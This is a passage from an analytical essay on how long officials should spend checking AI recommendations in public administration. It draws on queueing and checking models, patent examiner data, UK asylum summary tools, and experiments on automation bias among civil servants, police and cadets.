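Her break-even error rate and her share of missed errors are now both w times as high, up to the point where she stops checking altogether. If w is 2, she checks for 8.9 minutes instead of 12.3 and misses errors on 1.7% of files. In the model, this mild impatience adds only a minute and a half per file overall, because she finds very few errors in the last few minutes of a long check. If w is 10, she checks for less than a minute, which adds 33 minutes per file overall.

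An officer who is ten times more impatient checks an AI's answers for as long as one who believes the AI makes a tenth as many errors as it does. A researcher therefore cannot tell from an officer's errors why she skimmed. In the invented example, the system was wrong on 15% of files and the officer accepted wrong marks on 10%, which is what two minutes of checking per file would produce. She would stop after two minutes if she felt only a tenth of the harm of a missed error, if she thought the system was wrong on 1.3% of files, or if each minute felt like 12. Telling her the true error rate would help separate these explanations, because she should check longer only if she had underestimated it.

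Lijo finds a similar ambiguity in an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a business problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got it right. Those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes, and 70.6% got it right. The consultants with GPT-4 may have trusted it too much, or they may have seen little reason to spend longer on a problem with no real client.

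### Where the assumptions fail

An officer's chance of finding an error is rarely the same in every minute of checking. If she knows which page to open first, she will find most errors early and very few after that. Lijo tried two other patterns of detection, and in both the share of files with a missed error no longer stayed constant as the AI improved. The result about too much trust holds more generally. Lijo proves that, under any pattern, a person who believes the error rate is lower never checks for longer or misses fewer errors.

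A file is also finite, so an officer who reads all of it may catch every error, and further checking would find nothing more. The same was true of the briefs in Lijo's only experiment. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reviewed short briefs containing nine financial figures and could look up each figure in company filings. When 30% of the briefs contained an error and the reviewer knew it, no errors got through. When it was told that only 3% did, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. In another part of the experiment, where the reviewer was told the true error rates, 96% of reviews checked either every figure or none, whereas the theoretical model predicts something in between. The reviewer's instructions specified the costs, so the result demonstrates the logic but is weak evidence of how people behave.

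The model also leaves out false alarms. An officer looking for errors in a file can convince herself that a correct mark is wrong, as the officer in the invented example did twice. If longer checks produce more of these mistakes, the best checking time is shorter than the formula gives.

Finally, the formula uses the same error rate for every file. Suppose the AI is wrong on 1% of simple claims and 19% of complicated ones, and that the office receives equal numbers of each. An officer who knew this would spend 0.8 minutes on each simple claim and 15.5 on each complicated one. She would average 8.2 minutes per claim, compared with 12.3 for an officer who knew only the overall error rate of 10%, and would miss no more errors than that officer.

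### When skipping the check is the right decision

If an AI's error rate is below the break-even point, an official who checks every recommendation is wasting public money. Current systems can be this accurate. Lijo had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, write 140 of the financial briefs, and none contained an error. In a comparison on 20 of these briefs, the reviewer checked every figure and corrected nothing, and the whole process cost more than twice as much as having the stronger model write the brief alone. A full check made sense in that setting only if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. The 140 clean briefs give 95% confidence that the rate is below 2.1%.

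Somebody has to do the counting first. If k files have all turned out to be correct, the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is

$$1-0.05^{1/k}$$

The benefits officer needs 352 thoroughly checked files without an error to be this sure that the error rate is below 0.85%. After 49 clean files, the rate could still be almost 6%, and at that rate she should spend nearly ten minutes checking a file. The number of clean files needed grows with the harm a missed error would do. If the harm were a hundred times as great, as it might be when officials remove a child from a family, the office would need about 36,000 clean files. Few agencies could collect such a record before the system or the cases changed, so an AI's good record will rarely be enough to justify skipping checks on the most serious decisions.

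Officials can also ignore the AI and do the work themselves. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) includes this third option in a model of people who read AI-assisted research. Checking is best only when the AI's reliability is in a middle range, because people should ignore a very poor source and trust a very good one. Suppose a right answer saves an officer 30 minutes, relying on a wrong one loses her 600 minutes, and a check takes 12 minutes and always works. Checking is then best if the AI is right between 40% and 98% of the time. If the check takes more than about 29 minutes, the range disappears, and she should either trust the AI or ignore it. Checking a long AI summary of hundreds of consultation responses could easily take too long to be worthwhile, since doing it properly means reading the responses.

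### What officers believe about the error rate

Whether it makes sense to skip checking depends on the AI's true error rate, but an officer can act only on her estimate of it. Light checking makes a wrong estimate hard to correct. Suppose the AI is wrong on 10% of files and she believes the figure is 1%. She checks each file for 50 seconds, which is enough to find about 15% of the errors, so she finds a mistake in 1.5% of her files, close to the 1% she expected. Unless she hears about the errors she missed, she could keep underestimating the error rate for years.

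Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulates a population of such users. They learn how good the AI is only by checking its answers, and unchecked answers tend to look better than they are. The simulation used a poor AI and hard tasks, and its measure of overreliance gave more weight to worse mistakes. Overreliance was about 0.30 when users could not see whether others were checking. It rose to 0.51 when seeing colleagues accept unchecked answers made users more inclined to do the same. Biswas built that inclination into the model, so the simulation shows how the habit could spread through an office but is not evidence that it does.

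An AI's speed can also affect how much people trust it. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 people. In one study, participants imagined predicting a company's sales with help from either a colleague or an algorithm, and rated the accuracy of each prediction from 1 to 7.

| Source of the prediction | Quick prediction | Slow prediction |
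|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 |
| Algorithm | 4.91 | 4.69 |

Participants gave the colleague much more credit for taking time, while slowness hurt the algorithm slightly. About 81% of those asked about a human thought that predicting sales was difficult, and about 79% of those asked about an algorithm thought it was easy. Slowness therefore seems like diligence in a colleague, but like a sign that an algorithm is having trouble with a simple task. Speed also influenced choices with money at stake. In the last study, 200 people each picked three football predictions and earned a small bonus for every one that came true. They chose predictions that had supposedly taken one to three seconds over ones that had supposedly taken 11 to 13 seconds 63.5% of the time. The researchers assigned these times at random, so they were unrelated to accuracy.

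A more recent chatbot experiment seems to point the other way. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people use GPT-4o for writing and advice, and delayed the start of each reply by 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People rated the replies as more thoughtful after the longer delays (6.09 and 6.11 out of 7) than after 2 seconds (5.76). But the delay did not significantly change how much they trusted the information or what they did with it, such as how often they copied text.

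The two findings are probably compatible. When Efendić and colleagues told participants that a prediction was very difficult, participants judged slower predictions to be more accurate, whether they came from a person or an algorithm. People may think that writing and giving advice are difficult for a machine and that calculating a forecast is easy. If so, they would trust a risk score slightly more than they should because it appeared instantly, but speed would not increase their trust in a summary of a file. The effects on ratings of AI are small in both papers, and neither paper measured whether people checked an answer against other evidence.

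Fluent writing may make an AI's errors harder to notice. According to a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a chatbot's correct and invented answers can be equally fluent, confident and coherent. Many people check only when something seems wrong, as the participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* described, and a well-written error gives them no sign that anything is wrong. If an AI writes better, an officer could therefore think it makes fewer errors even when it doesn't. According to the same review, explanations can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers, perhaps because they make an answer feel complete.

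As models improve, errors also become rarer, and people are worse at finding rare things. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) explains that people who expect few targets demand more evidence before reporting one. Professionals such as radiologists show the same pattern. In several recent studies, however, the effect appeared only when people received feedback on their answers, so officers who never learn how their cases turned out may be less prone to it.

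*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) uses this research to argue that checking highly accurate output can take more effort as the AI improves. That may be true of the effort needed to find each error, but it does not mean that more errors get through. If Wolfe's figures applied to a benefits office, an AI with a 10% error rate would leave 1.6 undetected errors per 100 files, while one with a 1% error rate would leave 0.3. The total number of undetected errors would rise only if the number of files grew by a larger factor than the rate of undetected errors fell. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency whose applications triple because of AI while better screening halves its error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half.

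### The people waiting for a decision

A longer check also delays the claimants whose files are still waiting. If the AI is wrong on 10% of files, the officer spends about 13 minutes a file on average, 12 on the check and the rest on correcting errors, so she finishes 32 files in a seven-hour day. If 40 arrive each day, the backlog grows by eight a day, and after a month a new claimant waits about five working days longer. That delay can badly hurt people who have applied for housing or income support.

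She could keep up by cutting her checks to 9.6 minutes. She would then miss errors on about 1.5% of files instead of 0.85%, which may well be acceptable if it stops the queue from growing indefinitely. She would be skimming because of time pressure, not because she wants to finish. Time pressure also justifies much less skimming than one might expect, since with a caseload of 40 she still has time for checks more than ten times as long as the 50-second ones she made when she trusted the AI too much.

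When files arrive at random, delay becomes a problem even before the office reaches its limit. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard result from the mathematics of queues. If each file takes m minutes on average and officers are busy for a share ρ of their time, the average wait before anyone starts on a file is

$$W=\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{1+v}{2}\cdot m$$

where v measures how much the time per file varies. Suppose every file takes exactly ten minutes, so v is zero. If one officer handles the queue and is busy half the time, files wait five minutes, and an extra minute of checking raises this to 6.7. If she is busy 90% of the time, they wait 45 minutes, and the extra minute raises this to about nine hours. In a crowded office, a minute of checking really can cost many minutes, and a high w may reflect concern for the people waiting.

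Bartolucci and Vivo conclude that reviewers in a congested office have good reason to check fewer AI outputs and to check them less thoroughly. But their model also counts the missed errors that come back as complaints, appeals and corrections. These join the same queue, and a few take very long, so they lengthen it more than their average suggests. If the same office had to do all 600 minutes of work created by a missed error, crowding would increase the burden of missed errors and of checks by the same factor, and the 12-minute check would still keep the total workload lowest. Checks shorter than 12 minutes reduce the queue only if much of the burden of missed errors falls outside the office, for instance on claimants who never appeal.

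## Working conditions in government that favour quick agreement

Managers usually decide how many files an official gets, how much paperwork each outcome requires and how many colleagues share the work. These choices can push officials to agree quickly, even those who would rather read everything. The best evidence on the effect of time alone comes from an office that gave its staff no AI recommendations.

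### Patent examiners with less time

US patent examiners decide whether an invention is new and inventive enough for a patent, and spend an average of 19 hours on each application. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, Frakes and Wasserman studied what happens when examiners have less time. They used a Patent Office rule under which each promotion up the federal pay scale cuts an examiner's hours per application by about 10–15%. An examiner who rises from the junior grade GS-7 to GS-14 has roughly half the time for the same work.

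| Pay grade | Hours for an application in artificial intelligence | Hours for an application in compound tools |
|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 10.2 |

Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner's decisions across grades, using more than a million applications and about 9,000 examiners. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners should not have received better ones. Examiners granted a larger share of applications after every promotion. The share was about 19 percentage points higher at GS-14 than at GS-7, or 10 points higher after adjusting for years of experience. Overall, the Patent Office granted 68% of applications.

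Promotion changes other things besides time, but these explain the pattern less well. Growing experience does not seem to be the reason, because examiners who stayed at one grade long enough began to grant fewer patents, until the next promotion raised the rate again. Pay also rises within a grade, without a similar jump in grants. Weaker supervision is a more serious alternative, because the last two promotions let examiners sign off some or all of their own decisions, which might have made them less careful. However, the rate also rose at earlier promotions, which brought no such freedom. Rejections for obviousness also fell the most, and these take longest because the examiner has to piece together several earlier publications. Frakes and Wasserman accept that supervisors may informally relax their checks at the earlier promotions too, so they cannot fully rule out weaker supervision as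 an explanation.

One study judged the quality of US patents by whether applications for the same inventions also succeeded in Europe and Japan, where patent offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. Of about 172,000 US patents whose inventors had also applied there, 44% succeeded in both places. Patents granted by GS-14 examiners were seven percentage points less likely to do so than those granted by GS-7 examiners.

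A seven-point drop in the average success rate abroad implies a much lower rate for the extra patents. Suppose examiners grant 550 of every 1,000 applications at GS-7, and half of those patents, or 275, also succeed abroad. At GS-14 they grant 700, of which 43%, or 301, succeed. The 150 extra patents add only 26 successes, a rate of 17%. These round numbers are close to the study's, but slightly different grant rates would change the 17% considerably. A refusal in Europe or Japan also doesn't prove that a US patent is invalid.

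Examiners with less time granted more patents because granting an application takes less work than rejecting it. US law presumes that an application deserves a patent unless the examiner can state grounds for rejecting it. A grant needs almost no written justification, while a rejection needs a search and an argument, and the applicant may dispute it. The examiner can earn at most two work credits for an application whatever she decides, and the office expects her to meet a credit quota every two weeks.

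The patent examiners do not seem to have hurried by choice. Frakes and Wasserman quote a report that the Patent Office commissioned in 2010, in which examiners consistently asked for more time and one junior examiner described "essentially fighting for my life".

The study suggests that people with less time will choose whichever answer is easiest to complete, but it doesn't show that they will follow a machine. An AI tool can change which answer is easiest. For example, a tool that drafted convincing rejections could reduce or even reverse the bias towards granting patents. In a benefits office, the easiest answer is usually the one the system has marked, whether "pay" or "investigate", especially if officers have to give reasons only when they disagree.

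### When disagreeing takes more work

Rotterdam and the Leiden region use a system called Avola to advise staff on whether an applicant is entitled to welfare benefits. It applies rules that people wrote to match the law, so it is much simpler than a language model, but staff receive its output as a recommendation. *Rights of Rotterdam residents*, an entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, states that a member of staff always decides and may depart from the advice. The register's entry for the Leiden region, *Assess assistance application*, states that a member of staff always checks the advice.

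Register entries like these give little idea of what it is like to disagree with the system. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied Avola in an unnamed Dutch city with eight participants from the municipality, the ombudsman's office and civil society groups. One participant pointed out that the city's register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. De Troya and colleagues raise the possibility that caseworkers may be short of time and may have to write a justification for quality staff whenever they depart from Avola's advice. The entries for Rotterdam and Leiden mention no such requirement, but many offices could adopt one for good reasons, so its likely effects are worth examining.

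Suppose the benefits officer from the invented example has to write a 15-minute report for every override.

| Decision | Extra work | Who examines it | Her position if it proves wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the mark | None | Nobody, unless the claimant complains | She followed the system, as her colleagues would have done |
| Override the mark | 15-minute report | Quality staff | She rejected the system's advice and signed the reasons |

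If an officer overrides four marks, the reports take an hour of her day, which cuts the time for each of her 40 files from ten and a half minutes to nine. If she is behind by the afternoon, she may let a doubtful mark stand because another report would put her further behind.

She only has to find a mark plausible to accept it, but to override it she has to find the document that contradicts it, connect that document to the rules and write a report that will persuade a stranger. She may think a mark is probably wrong but be unable to make that case, so she accepts it.

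An officer who must write a report each time she disagrees with the system may stop looking for errors at all. In the checking model, an officer who feels the equivalent of 60 minutes of the harm from a missed error checks each file for about two minutes when the system is wrong on 15% of them. The report raises the time needed to correct an error from ten minutes to 25, which cuts her checking to about 15 seconds per file. The report is meant to improve her reasons for disagreeing, but in the model it mainly discourages her from looking for errors.

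The risk of blame also encourages officials to agree. An official who wrongly accepts the AI's mark may never be found out, but one who wrongly overrides it has signed an account of the mistake that quality staff have already read.

There is a reasonable case for the rule, because written reasons make it harder for an officer to refuse a claim on a whim, help colleagues treat similar claimants alike and help developers find the system's errors. The rule can also reduce errors overall if the officer still reads the files. In the drift diffusion model, it raises the threshold of evidence for overriding. Suppose the careful officer now needs 50% more evidence to override a mark and 20% less to accept one, so that her average time stays at 7.6 minutes. She would accept 19% of wrong marks instead of 12%, but override only 4% of right marks instead of 12%. If the system is right on 85% of files,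 her total error rate would fall from 12% to about 6%.

Whether the rule helps therefore depends on how often the system is wrong and whether officers keep reading, and an office may know neither. The city that de Troya and colleagues studied did not track Avola's error rate, and its assessment of the system's effect on fundamental rights stated only that errors were too marginal to quantify. The Rotterdam entry states that wrong advice can only result from incorrect information. The rules themselves may contain no errors, but incorrect information is common enough in people's files. De Troya and colleagues give the example of an outdated government record, which could lead Avola to advise refusing benefits to someone entitled to them. A caseworker who believes that the software simply applies the law may see no reason to check the record.

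### Fewer people to check

Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, told a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop, meaning having a person oversee what an AI system does, was "untenable" in government because the resources no longer existed. He said cutbacks had left the department without the staff or contract support for such oversight, so it would have to let AI tools do the work and then report back (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

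The remark is weaker evidence about public decisions than it may sound. Rojas was talking about AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, on the department's computer networks, not about farm loans or food assistance claims. He wanted the agents to have minimal privileges, and would let them run without a person only where an agency had good risk management, had analysed its networks and could monitor the tools continuously. He also called for more regulation of AI. He was one official speaking at a conference, so his view is not necessarily the department's policy.

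Officials from other agencies at the same event described different approaches. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, supported keeping humans in the loop and compared using AI carelessly to giving a child a gun. The National Institutes of Health is building shared infrastructure to apply its data and spending rules to AI tools. The National Nuclear Security Administration permits only specific models and monitors them continuously. Natalie Buda Smith of the Library of Congress said that employees proposed more AI experiments than her team could support, which suggests that supervising AI also requires staff.

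Rojas's proposal removes the person from the loop. An agency that loses staff may instead keep its remaining officials in the loop and give each of them more files, which is harder to notice from outside because an official still signs every decision. If ten benefits officers share 400 files a day and three of them leave, the other seven have 57 files each and a little over seven minutes for each file. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) argues that scarce time and productivity targets can make deferring to AI rational for the individual, and that repeated exposure to helpful output then makes it routine. This is an opinion article by a social psychologist and gives no figures from government offices, but its first claim fits what happened at the Patent Office, where the law and the quota made one answer easier to give than the other.

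### Counting the minutes saved

Agencies also buy AI tools to relieve overworked staff. Asylum officials in the UK may have to read an interview transcript of 50 pages or more before deciding a claim. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports on pilots of two tools between May and December 2024. One summarises interview transcripts, and the other finds and summarises government information about conditions in the claimant's country.

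Officials with the summaries took 23 minutes (32%) less to review transcripts than a comparison group, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. The officials logged the times themselves, and the comparison group covered only 95 cases.

Technical specialists checked each summary for accuracy before any official saw it. They removed 9% of the summaries because of errors or missing information, and those cases went ahead without AI. The saving of 23 minutes covers only the officials' reading of the transcripts, not the specialists' checks, and the evaluation does not report how long those took. If the removed summaries saved no time, the average saving across all the summaries was about 21 minutes. If a specialist needed longer than that to compare a summary with a long transcript, the check would have cancelled out the saving.

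The pilot found no sign that the summaries made decisions worse. Quality reviewers approved a similar proportion of decisions in both groups, and none of the 11 officials interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. However, the specialists had already removed the summaries they judged faulty, so the pilot could not show what officials do with a faulty one. Interviews may also miss such influence, just as confidence ratings did in the pathology experiment.

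The summaries also did not cite the parts of the transcript they drew on, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. Some officials said this limited the time they saved. It must also have made checking slower, since anyone who doubted a sentence had to search the transcript for its source.

The summary tool went into regular use on 27 April 2026. In answer to a parliamentary question, a Home Office minister said that officials must still read all the evidence before deciding a claim (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*), which makes it less clear how the tool saves time. An official may read a transcript faster because a good summary has already told her what the claim is about, or she may skip pages that the summary seems to cover. The pilot recorded total reading time, so it cannot show how much of the saving came from each, but skipping pages would be incompatible with the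 minister's answer.

Specialists no longer check every summary. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that campaigns on the issue, reports that experts checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July, and that sampled summaries had a higher error rate than those in the pilot. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 45 of the 203 summaries the Home Office checked (22%) failed. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be between 16% and 28%. The checkers may have applied a different standard from the pilot's, and a failed summary need not lead to a wrong decision. Still, officials using the tool now have less protection from faulty summaries than the pilot's participants had. The tool also runs on an old OpenAI model, either GPT-4 or GPT-4o (accounts differ),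 so a newer one might make fewer errors.

The Home Office told the press that trained caseworkers make all the decisions, that it regularly monitors the tools and that it will publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The borders inspectorate had earlier found that one tool's effectiveness and reliability "were varied". Outsiders cannot easily examine the pilots. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the ICO, the UK's information regulator, decided that the department could withhold the information requested about how it evaluated the pilots.

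The policy search tool saved more time, about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 when writing the decision. Users have to open the full policy document as well as the AI's summary, but the evaluation does not report how much of each document they read. They logged all the time they spent researching country policy, so the saving should already account for any checking. They said the tool gave enough information and references for 82% of queries, which measures their satisfaction rather than the accuracy of the answers.

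Another British tool summarises the evidence in referrals to the Disclosure and Barring Service, which keeps lists of people who may not work with children or vulnerable adults. Employers are legally required to refer certain cases to the service. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) describes the government's transparency record for the tool. The summary appears when a caseworker first opens a case that has come through the online portal. Unlike the asylum summaries in the pilot, it cites the document behind each point, which should make checking quicker.

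The record lists undue reliance on the summaries as a risk. Its remedies are training, guidance, management oversight, quality assurance and a requirement to review the original documents. Illingworth objects that these mostly amount to telling people to rely on the tool less. About 16 caseworkers handle some 1,200 referrals a month, or three or four a day each. If they did nothing else, they would have about two hours for each referral, far more than the ten minutes in the invented benefits office. The volume alone does not force caseworkers to skim, though a long file could easily take two hours.

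Omissions are the hardest errors for these caseworkers to catch. The tool has automated checks that its statements follow from the evidence it retrieved, but Illingworth points out that it could miss a page altogether and still pass them, and every citation in the summary would lead to a real document. Following the citations would not reveal the omission. A caseworker would have to read the pages that the summary did not cite, which a busy person is most likely to skip. The service tested the tool on invented data, 15 redacted training cases and roughly 140 real ones, but according to Illingworth it has not published an accuracy figure.

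| Tool | Claimed saving | Does it include checking? |
|---|---|---|
| Home Office interview summaries | 23 minutes a case | Includes the official's own reading, but not the specialists' check of every summary |
| Home Office policy search | 37 minutes a case | Should include the official's own checking, but nobody measured how thorough it was |
| Barring referral summaries | No figure in Illingworth's account | Not applicable |
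| US State Department chatbot | About two hours a week per person | Not stated |

The State Department figure is an official's estimate that Will reported from the Washington conference. None of the four tools has a published figure for the time an office later spends correcting errors its staff missed.

### The agencies' case for speed

Slow decisions also harm people. In April 2025, asylum appeals took nearly 50 weeks on average, according to EIN, a British immigration law information service. Appellants spend that time not knowing whether they can stay. At the Disclosure and Barring Service, a delay can leave a dangerous person in contact with children or keep an innocent person under suspicion.

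The Patent Office also has to weigh careful decisions against quick ones. In *Comments on Examination Time Goals*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) estimate that the office would issue about 40,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as much time as those at pay grade GS-7. But with a fixed budget, it would also process fewer applications, and inventors would wait longer. Frakes and Wasserman do not claim to know the right balance, but they suspect that the office overvalues output because it can count finished applications more easily than it can measure their quality. They calculate that more careful examination would save more in avoided lawsuits than it would cost. They suggest that the office run controlled experiments with different time allowances.

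A tool that saves time on easy files can in principle improve decisions on hard ones. If 30 of the benefits officer's 40 daily files are simple and AI cuts the time for each of these from ten and a half minutes to six, she saves 135 minutes. If she spends them on the ten hard files, each gets 24 minutes instead of ten and a half. Her manager could instead raise the quota to 59 files a day with the same mix. Nineteen more claimants would then get an answer each day, but each hard file would get no more time than before.

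Either choice may be right, depending on the length of the queue and the harm a wrong decision would do. But only the first supports the argument that AI lets officials concentrate on difficult cases, and the average time saved per file is the same under both. The Home Office evaluation does not report what officials did with the time they saved. To find out, an agency would have to record how long its staff spend on the hardest cases before and after introducing a tool.

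## How often officials follow algorithmic recommendations

Researchers have studied how often officials follow algorithmic recommendations through experiments with civil servants, police officers and military cadets, and through records from courts and child welfare offices. In most of these studies, officials followed the algorithm less than the popular account predicts. That account expects them to accept nearly every recommendation because accepting takes less work than rejecting. But in a few systems in regular use, officials almost never override the recommendations.

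### Civil servants and a teacher's contract

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three survey experiments in the Netherlands. Participants imagined sitting on a school board that could keep only two of three new teachers. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Half read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and half that consultants had. All read that the scores were 95% accurate.

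The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation, so participants had to decide which source to believe. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc counted participants as following the score if they let the lowest-scoring teacher go. To test for automation bias, they checked whether participants followed scores from an algorithm more often than the same scores from human experts.

| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
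|---|---|---|
| 605 members of the public | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 members of the public | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The small differences in the first two experiments could easily be due to chance. In the last experiment, the civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the consultants (p = 0.006). The paper's abstract describes this experiment as "supporting our prior findings as to automation bias", meaning the earlier finding that there was none.

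Some people showed automation bias in the usual sense, following the algorithm against the other evidence, but only about one in 20 civil servants did so. It is not clear that this was a mistake, because the invented case had no correct answer. Anyone who believed the scores were 95% accurate had good reason to prefer them to a few lines from a personnel officer. The many people who ignored the score may have relied on it too little.

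The experiment also made it very easy to disagree with the score, because the evaluation that contradicted it was in the same table. Each participant made only one such decision, with a system they had never used. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that officials may defer more after working for a while with a system that performs well.

### The childcare benefits scandal and selective adherence

The civil servants answered the survey in February 2021, a few weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used an algorithm to flag benefit applications for review, based partly on nationality. Officials then checked the flagged applications by hand. They wrongly accused many families of fraud, often families with a migration background, and ordered some to repay tens of thousands of euros. The Dutch data protection authority ruled that both the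 automated selection and the officials' investigations were discriminatory.

The scandal probably explains why the civil servants were so wary of the algorithm. A third of them mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, a difference that could be due to chance. The distrust may therefore have been a reaction to recent news and could fade.

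Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice mainly when it matches a stereotype. In the second and third experiments, they gave the lowest-scoring teacher a typical Dutch surname for some participants and a Moroccan one, El Amrani, for others.

| Share who let the lowest-scoring teacher go | Dutch name | Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|
| Public, algorithm's score | 10.6% | 11.6% |
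| Public, consultants' score | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, algorithm's score | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, consultants' score | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Across both sources of advice, 12.3% of participants from the public let the teacher go when the name was Moroccan, compared with 8.6% when it was Dutch. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc treat this as evidence of selective adherence to algorithms as well as to people. However, the difference is significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), and nearly all of it comes from participants who thought consultants had produced the scores. Among those who saw an algorithm's score, the name made a difference of one percentage point, with a margin of error of about six points. The experiment therefore can't show whether people apply stereotypes to algorithmic advice.

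The civil servants, by contrast, were less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. The participants may also have wanted to avoid appearing prejudiced, since the survey panel had links to the government.

Evidence from American courts fits selective adherence better. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe a study of Kentucky by Stevenson (2018), in which judges were more likely to accept low risk scores for white defendants and to override similar scores for black defendants. An official can therefore reject many recommendations and still be a poor safeguard against a biased system. An overall acceptance rate would not show this pattern.

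### Police officers who already had a view

Advice can also match an official's professional judgment. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *Just Like I Thought*, gave 124 Dutch police officers up to three scenarios: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. A mock AI system predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended one of two places to intercept them. The researchers knew from interviews with officers which place most would choose anyway. For example, officers expect cash machine robbers to flee by car along a motorway. The AI sometimes recommended the place near the motorway and sometimes the other one, with or without a short explanation.

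| Average trust in the recommendation (1 to 7) | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Matched officers' usual judgment | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Went against it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted the advice significantly more when it matched their usual judgment, and those who trusted it more were more likely to follow it. The explanations had no significant effect. Selten and colleagues conclude that automation bias seems to be a less prominent risk in this kind of work. But officers' trust in advice that contradicted their usual judgment was still above the midpoint of the scale.

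When officers follow advice because they already agree with it, the advice doesn't change their decision. But it could make them more confident in a mistaken view and give them less reason to look for evidence against it. An officer who wants to finish a file could find a recommendation that matches their own view as useful as one that supplies the whole answer.

### Identifying aircraft in a few seconds

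Security decisions often allow less time. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether each of ten aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. The participants were members of the public, not officials. They had seven or ten seconds to answer for each aircraft, then usually saw a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

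People changed their answer after 23% of the recommendations. The researchers chose at random whether each recommendation was right, so about half should have contradicted the person's first answer. People may therefore have changed their answer in nearly half of the cases where they disagreed with the recommendation.

People with a little knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to switch. Their predicted rate was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people with a little knowledge overestimate their understanding of AI. People also switched more often in the harder rounds, but in those rounds they saw less of the aircraft and had less time, so haste alone may not explain the increase.

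A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. The totals behind these percentages seem to include trials in which the advice was right. The paper's statistical model estimates that, when the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%.

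Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. But the 45% probably includes many people who already agreed with the advice, because the study counted someone as following advice only if they switched to it. If its 516 cadet trials were all the easy rounds with AI advice, as their number suggests, about half had correct advice, and the 229 recorded rejections would be nearly 90% of those. Many of these cadets probably had the right answer already, since the cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly.

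The cadets' greater resistance to wrong advice is more convincing, because it remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. Kahn and colleagues suggest it may come from military training, but the two surveys were three years apart, and attitudes to AI may have changed in that time. The time limit applied only to the first answer, and everyone had it in these rounds. The results therefore show that people can resist bad advice after a hurried look, but they don't show how much the hurry affected them.

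### Judges

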